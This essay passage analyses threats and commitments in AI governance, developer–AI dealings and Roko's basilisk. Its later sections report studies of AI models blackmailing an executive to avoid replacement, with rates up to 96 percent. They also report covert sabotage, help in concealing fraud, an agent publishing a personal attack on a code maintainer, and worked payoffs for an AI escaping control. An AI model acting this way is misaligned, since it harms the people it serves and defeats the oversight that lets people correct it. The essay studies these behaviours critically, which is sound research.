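Yudkowsky's message to North Korea is phrased as a warning, but whether it is one depends on the coalition's beliefs. Suppose the coalition counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 and an airstrike, including the risk of war, as a loss of 50. If it thinks the data centre has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the expected loss from doing nothing is 100, so it will strike regardless of what North Korea has committed to. If it puts the chance at 1 percent, the expected loss is only 10. It would then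 strike only to keep its word, and North Korea could protect itself by visibly committing not to comply.

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. But that figure covers all future AI development, and a single illegal data centre might account for only a small part of the risk. The coalition might still strike if it expected other countries to copy an unpunished violation. A single violator, like the lone taxpayer, would then gain nothing by committing not to comply, though a large group of states might.

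The target's own beliefs matter too. If North Korea's leaders also saw a 10 percent chance of extinction and valued survival as highly, they would expect to lose 100 from the data centre even if nobody attacked it. They would want to stop, as long as others did too. So the coalition needs force mainly against governments that don't share its fear, which are also the ones most likely to think the coalition is bluffing.

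Here the coalition has an advantage over a lone saboteur, because its members have given up their own most advanced AI development. That sacrifice is evidence that they think the danger is real. An outsider might still suspect that they want to keep everyone else weak, especially if it thinks they are cheating.

Enforcement is harder if the violator is one of the two leading members. If the United States caught China cheating, or the reverse, the injured side would have no stronger power to turn to and much the same options as under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to verified agreements, because they don't expect wary rivals to accept a voluntary halt that nobody can enforce. Barnett and Scher are also looking for ways to get from mutual sabotage to a halt.

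Force would be a poor way to recruit members, because a treaty that a state signs under an unlawful threat of force is void. Scher and colleagues would instead offer states security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanction those that still refused. They acknowledge that no government was ready for such an agreement in 2025.

### Could a leading state promise restraint?

Much of the danger in the first example came from what the rival thought the leading state would do with its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it had AI that would let it do so easily.

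In their model, a rival attacks if

p > c/V,

where p is the chance that the leading state would use its advantage against the rival, c is the rival's cost of fighting, and V is what the rival would lose by being dominated. With the earlier costs of 5 and 100, the limit is again 5 percent. A promise that lowered the rival's estimate from 8 to 4 percent would therefore be enough to prevent the attack, even though the rival still had doubts.

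A promise of restraint is hard to trust because it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. An aggressive government would make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it. A penalty would deter that government only if it were at least as large as the gain from domination. If the government valued domination at 200, a reputational loss of 50 would not deter it. Other countries might also have little power left to punish it.

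Spending money now to prove good intentions doesn't help either. An aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would be willing to spend as much. Rivals must also allow for a change of government, or for leaders who become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

Patell and Guest suggest several partial remedies. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave. It could also keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. More speculatively, it could build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked. But rivals would need to check that the safeguards worked and that no secret systems lacked them, and the methods for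 checking are still immature.

They conclude that it would be very hard to make a credible promise to a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and want to use it. They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure, which seems the more likely case. They don't claim that restraint is the best strategy. Restraint is also risky, because if a state can bind itself, others can use threats to make it accept commitments that go well beyond leaving them alone.

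A promise of restraint also can't reassure a rival that fears the leading state will lose control of its AI. The leading state's good intentions wouldn't prevent that, so the rival has the same reason to attack as before.

### Existing American policy

The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest also mention that the defence authorisation bill for 2026 provides for a steering committee on advanced AI in the Department of Defense. The committee would propose safeguards against misuse, among other tasks. Patell and Guest suggest it could also reaffirm that the United States won't use such AI for a first strike.

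The way American presidents have used force makes such promises harder to believe. Presidents ordered air strikes in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without first asking Congress, and the Trump administration said it didn't need congressional approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American effort to stop that programme as an example of the preemption they have in mind. This record makes an American threat of sabotage more credible, but it also gives rivals a reason to doubt that the United States would hold back if it were far ahead.

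Patell and Guest propose requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. They would also tighten the rules on covert action, which sometimes let a president give advance notice to only eight congressional leaders, or give none and explain why later. A law that covered only open warfare would do little to reassure a rival that expected a secret attack.

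## Threats between AI developers and AI systems

The threats described so far came from people, even when the dispute was about AI. But an AI system that can send emails and publish articles can make threats too, and its developer can threaten it. Most of the arguments below require only that the prospect of some outcome changes what the system does. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at the research group Redwood Research, likewise takes the view that it doesn't matter whether the systems have inner experiences, as long as they respond to incentives.

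### When developers threaten AI systems

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "threats" to mean actions that a developer takes only or mainly because the AI doesn't want them, in the hope of changing its incentives. Developers often do things to an AI system that it might resist if it could, such as retraining or replacing it, but he doesn't count these as threats in themselves.

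This is close to the precommitment test. A developer that catches a model cheating will retrain it because it wants a model that doesn't cheat, even if the model was always going to ignore the prospect of retraining. Telling the model this in advance is a warning. A developer might instead say that if the model cheats, it will erase copies of the model's older versions, which the model wants kept and which cost almost nothing to keep. That is a threat, because the developer would have no reason to erase them if it knew the model would ignore what it said.

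Some numbers show where threats come in. Suppose an AI system gets 10 if it does its job, 100 if it escapes its developer's control, and 0 if it tries to escape and fails, because the developer then shuts it down. If an attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, it is worth 20 on average, so the system tries. The developer can prevent this in three ways:

| What the developer changes | How far it has to go |
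|---|---|
| The chance that an escape succeeds | Below 10 percent |
| The payoff from doing the job | Above 20 |
| The payoff from a failed escape | Below -12.5 |

Better security and better pay may be expensive, but neither is a threat. Shutting the system down after a failed escape isn't a threat either, since the developer would do that to protect itself. But to lower the system's payoff from 0 to below -12.5, the developer has to do something more that the system hates and that the developer has no other reason to do.

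#### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith thinks developers should be very wary of such punishments. He argues on moral grounds that some future AI systems will probably be moral patients, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. He finds it troubling that developers create these systems and shape their motives and options to suit people, and much more disturbing if developers also punish them, especially if the systems have no fair way to decline to take part. At a minimum, he wants punishment of an AI to meet the standards we apply to people. It should be limited, humane, proportionate and responsive to the offender's state of mind, even if something harsher would deter better. He adds that our current standards for punishing people may themselves be too low.

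The no-interaction baseline is of little help in judging such cases. Without the developer, the AI would never have existed, and it is hard to say whether being punished is worse for an AI than never existing.

Carlsmith's other argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems matter morally. He thinks threats between powerful agents are probably the worst way for the future to go wrong, because an agent that carries out a threat works to harm someone else when doing so no longer achieves anything. He suspects that wise civilisations try hard not to be the first to introduce threats into a relationship. People have a selfish reason to do the same, since AI systems may one day have power over them.

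He offers this tentatively, and it would be hard to test. An AI that stood to gain by threatening people might do so however well they had treated it. But AI systems learn from written records, and Anthropic's experiments, described below, suggest that even fiction about AI affects how these systems behave. A developer that threatens its models may be giving later models examples to learn from.

#### Is this just deterrence?

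One reply is that lowering the payoff of misconduct is ordinary deterrence. A state that commits to imprisoning burglars does the same, and few people consider that extortion. On this view, a developer facing a system that would gain 100 by escaping should make a failed attempt as unattractive as possible for the system, and commit to doing so.

The reply is that the AI could then reasonably refuse to be deterred. The developer wants to punish only because it expects the prospect of punishment to deter the AI, so it is threatening the AI. The reasons for a person to commit to refusing threats also apply to the AI. An AI that followed functional decision theory, for example, might ignore the -12.5 and try to escape anyway. The developer would then have to carry out a pointless punishment or show that it had been bluffing.

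The developer might still punish one system to frighten others. But if that system ignores the punishment, others with the same training probably will too. The comparison with burglars also supports only part of the reply. Shutting down a dangerous AI protects people, as locking up a burglar does, but any further punishment is a threat, like the years a state adds to a sentence only to frighten people.

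#### Payment instead of punishment

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, advises developers to offer AI systems compensation for cooperating and not to threaten or punish them. The compensation might be money to spend on harmless projects, computing time, or a promise to preserve the system. In return, a system might admit that it doesn't share its developer's goals, which developers badly want to know.

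A developer can also withhold payment from a system that misbehaves. Carlsmith is more comfortable with this than with punishment. If a plumber tries to steal from you, he argues, you may refuse to pay him, but that is different from trying to hurt him. He admits the line can be hard to draw. If a developer normally preserves all its models, for instance, refusing to preserve one looks more like punishment than like withheld pay.

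There is some evidence that AI systems respond to offers. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, sometimes with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered the model a deal, it accepted more than 75 percent of the time. Offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it raise its objection with Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models.

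An AI may not believe the offer. Researchers regularly put AI systems in simulations without telling them, so a promised payment could be part of a test. If the system in the example thought it had an even chance of getting paid, the developer would have to offer it an extra 20 instead of an extra 10. The same doubt also weakens threats, because a system that suspects it is in a simulation has less reason to fear the punishment.

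Payment can also turn into protection money. If a system learns that its developer pays for evidence of past scheming, it has a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. The developer can use the precommitment test to decide whether to pay. Paying a system to stay benefits both sides if it would try to escape even from a developer that never paid. But if the system would misbehave only because it expected a payment for stopping, the developer should commit to refusing.

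### When AI systems threaten people

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers to see whether they would harm the people they worked for (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In the best-known scenario, a model learned from a fictional company's emails that the company was about to replace it and that the person responsible was having an affair. The researchers left it two real options, accepting its replacement or trying blackmail.

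Many of the models chose blackmail. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* quotes one message that ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The figures in the table are Nolan's, except the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is from NDTV.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
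| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Some models resorted to blackmail much less often. Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* gives rates of 12 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 percent for its o4-mini. But the researchers tested these three models on adapted versions of the scenario, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

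In the scenario, the model is threatening to expose the executive's affair. The company isn't threatening the model, because it demands nothing. Exposing the affair would gain the model nothing once the company had wiped it, so the model would have no reason to expose an executive who was certain to go ahead with the replacement, unless it expected the scandal itself to stop the replacement.

#### Doubts about the tests

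Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers other options. The Decoder says the 96 percent figure for Claude Opus 4 comes from a text-only version of the test. The researchers had also tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's own models, so ranking developers by these rates is risky. In an even more artificial scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models took actions that led to an executive's death.

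It also isn't clear that the models blackmailed people because they expected it to work. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that the models had calculated that harmful behaviour was the best path. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) instead blamed gaps in the models' safety training. They think a model treats this unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of well-behaved AI systems reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

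If this explanation is right, a company's policy of never giving in to blackmail might not deter such a model, because a model acting out a story may not be weighing its gains. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the executive never gives in to blackmail and seeing whether the rate of blackmail falls.

#### Models in 2026

The Next Web (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation. But Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 partly on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, yet it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike those in its training. Training on scenarios that closely resemble a test can therefore improve a model's score without fixing the underlying problem.

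Kutasov and colleagues found that training an AI on good behavior worked better when the examples included reasons. When they trained Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI turning down chances to misbehave, its average rate of misconduct in three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which an AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Because these examples had little in common with the tests, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

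*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) still found other kinds of misconduct in simulations with models from six developers, including cases of secret sabotage and of helping users conceal fraud. The researchers deliberately searched for failures, so their results don't show how common such behavior is in ordinary use.

They also mention a case outside the laboratory, in which an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into changing his mind. Like many compellent threats, this began with the punishment. But an article already published gives its target little reason to comply unless he expects the agent to withdraw it if he complies, or to publish more if he refuses.

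#### What an AI may do when it disagrees

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its models. According to passages that Lynch and colleagues quote, Claude should not sabotage its work, secretly hold back effort, or deceive or manipulate the people it answers to. Blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement would clearly violate these principles.

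These passages rule out hidden resistance, but an AI that disagrees can still object openly or decline a task. Openness also helps the developer, which learns of the disagreement and can respond. Declining isn't a threat if the AI would decline even knowing that the developer would never change course. If it refused unrelated work to force a change, it would be making a threat under the precommitment test, much as a striker does.

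OpenAI has also published a document of this kind, the Model Spec. Google had not published a comparable one for its Gemini models by the summer of 2026, according to Lynch and colleagues.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010, a user called Roko described a threat from a hypothetical AI on Less Wrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. People later named it Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look.

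Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI that wants to protect humanity. The sooner people build it, the more harm it can prevent, so it would want people in the past to have helped as much as they could. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes his suggestion that such an AI might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than all their disposable income. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to give more. People who had never thought about it would be safe, because the threat couldn't influence them.

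*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) sets out some unusual premises that the argument needs. One, from timeless decision theory (a forerunner of functional decision theory), is that an agent can act on a commitment it never made in advance. Another is that the AI could recreate or simulate people from the past, and so punish even those who had died. The threat then works only on people who care what happens to such copies.

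LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* illustrates the logic with two agents, Alice, who lives first, and Bob, who comes later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows the program exactly, so Bob seems able to blackmail her before he exists.

#### Why refusal removes the incentive

Suppose the AI and a person who has heard of it have the payoffs of the running example. If the person's policy is to ignore such threats, the AI gets -5 from a policy of punishing and 0 from a policy of leaving the person alone. An AI that can work out what people in the past would do can also work this out, so it has no reason to adopt the punishing policy. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a comment quoted in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, writing that "rational agents ignore blackmail threats".

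Refusing is also much easier here than in a kidnapping, because there is no hostage and a person can refuse by carrying on as before.

#### Why the punishment would serve nothing

The AI can't punish anyone until it exists, and punishing people then can't make them have built it sooner. According to LessWrong, the AI would by default see punishment as a waste of resources. Kidnappers may punish people who refuse their demands in order to protect their reputation, but this AI has no reason to do so because nobody will need to build it again.

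An AI might still carry out the threat if its decision theory told it to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to earlier. But it would have wanted to commit to punishing people only if their behaviour depended on that commitment. Alice can respond to Bob because she knows his program, whereas nobody knows the program of a future superintelligence. A frightened person is therefore responding to an AI he has imagined, and he will imagine the same one whether or not the real AI punishes anyone. Since the real AI gets the same help either way, it is better off by 5 for each person it doesn't punish.

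Yudkowsky also has a simpler objection. He thinks there is roughly zero chance that a well-meaning AI would torture people for not helping it, and says that if he expected a design to do this, he would build a different one.

#### Remaining objections

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned discussion of it for several years. He later called the deletion "a huge mistake". According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, people who write about the episode often overlook that most Less Wrong users never accepted the argument. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, however, argues that the usual reasons for dismissing the threat are inconclusive.

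The dissent has some basis, because a commitment to refuse protects a target only if the threatener adapts to it, and an AI might commit itself to punishing people whatever their policy was. But like the secret doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, that commitment couldn't influence the people it was aimed at, because people who lived before the AI can't see it. The AI would therefore gain nothing by making it.

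Such an AI might also make enemies. The Alignment Forum's page on the subject cites Yudkowsky's argument about commitment races. He holds that sane agents would strongly oppose anyone who threatens to do whatever others most hate, because they don't want to live in a world where people negotiate that way. This resembles Carlsmith's worry about being the first to make threats. Such opposition would give an AI that expected to deal with other powerful agents another reason not to punish anyone.

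The last objection is that even a tiny chance of a terrible punishment might be worth avoiding, much as Pascal argued that one should believe in God in case hell exists. But one can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for having helped the first one, or one that punishes anybody who gave in to threats. People who still worry about the basilisk point out that these chances needn't cancel exactly. Yet nobody knows enough about future AI systems to tell which is most likely, so the fear gives no reliable guidance about what to do. A person who gives in anyway is certain to lose something, and if any future AI bases its policy on how people respond to such threats, he gives it more reason to make them.
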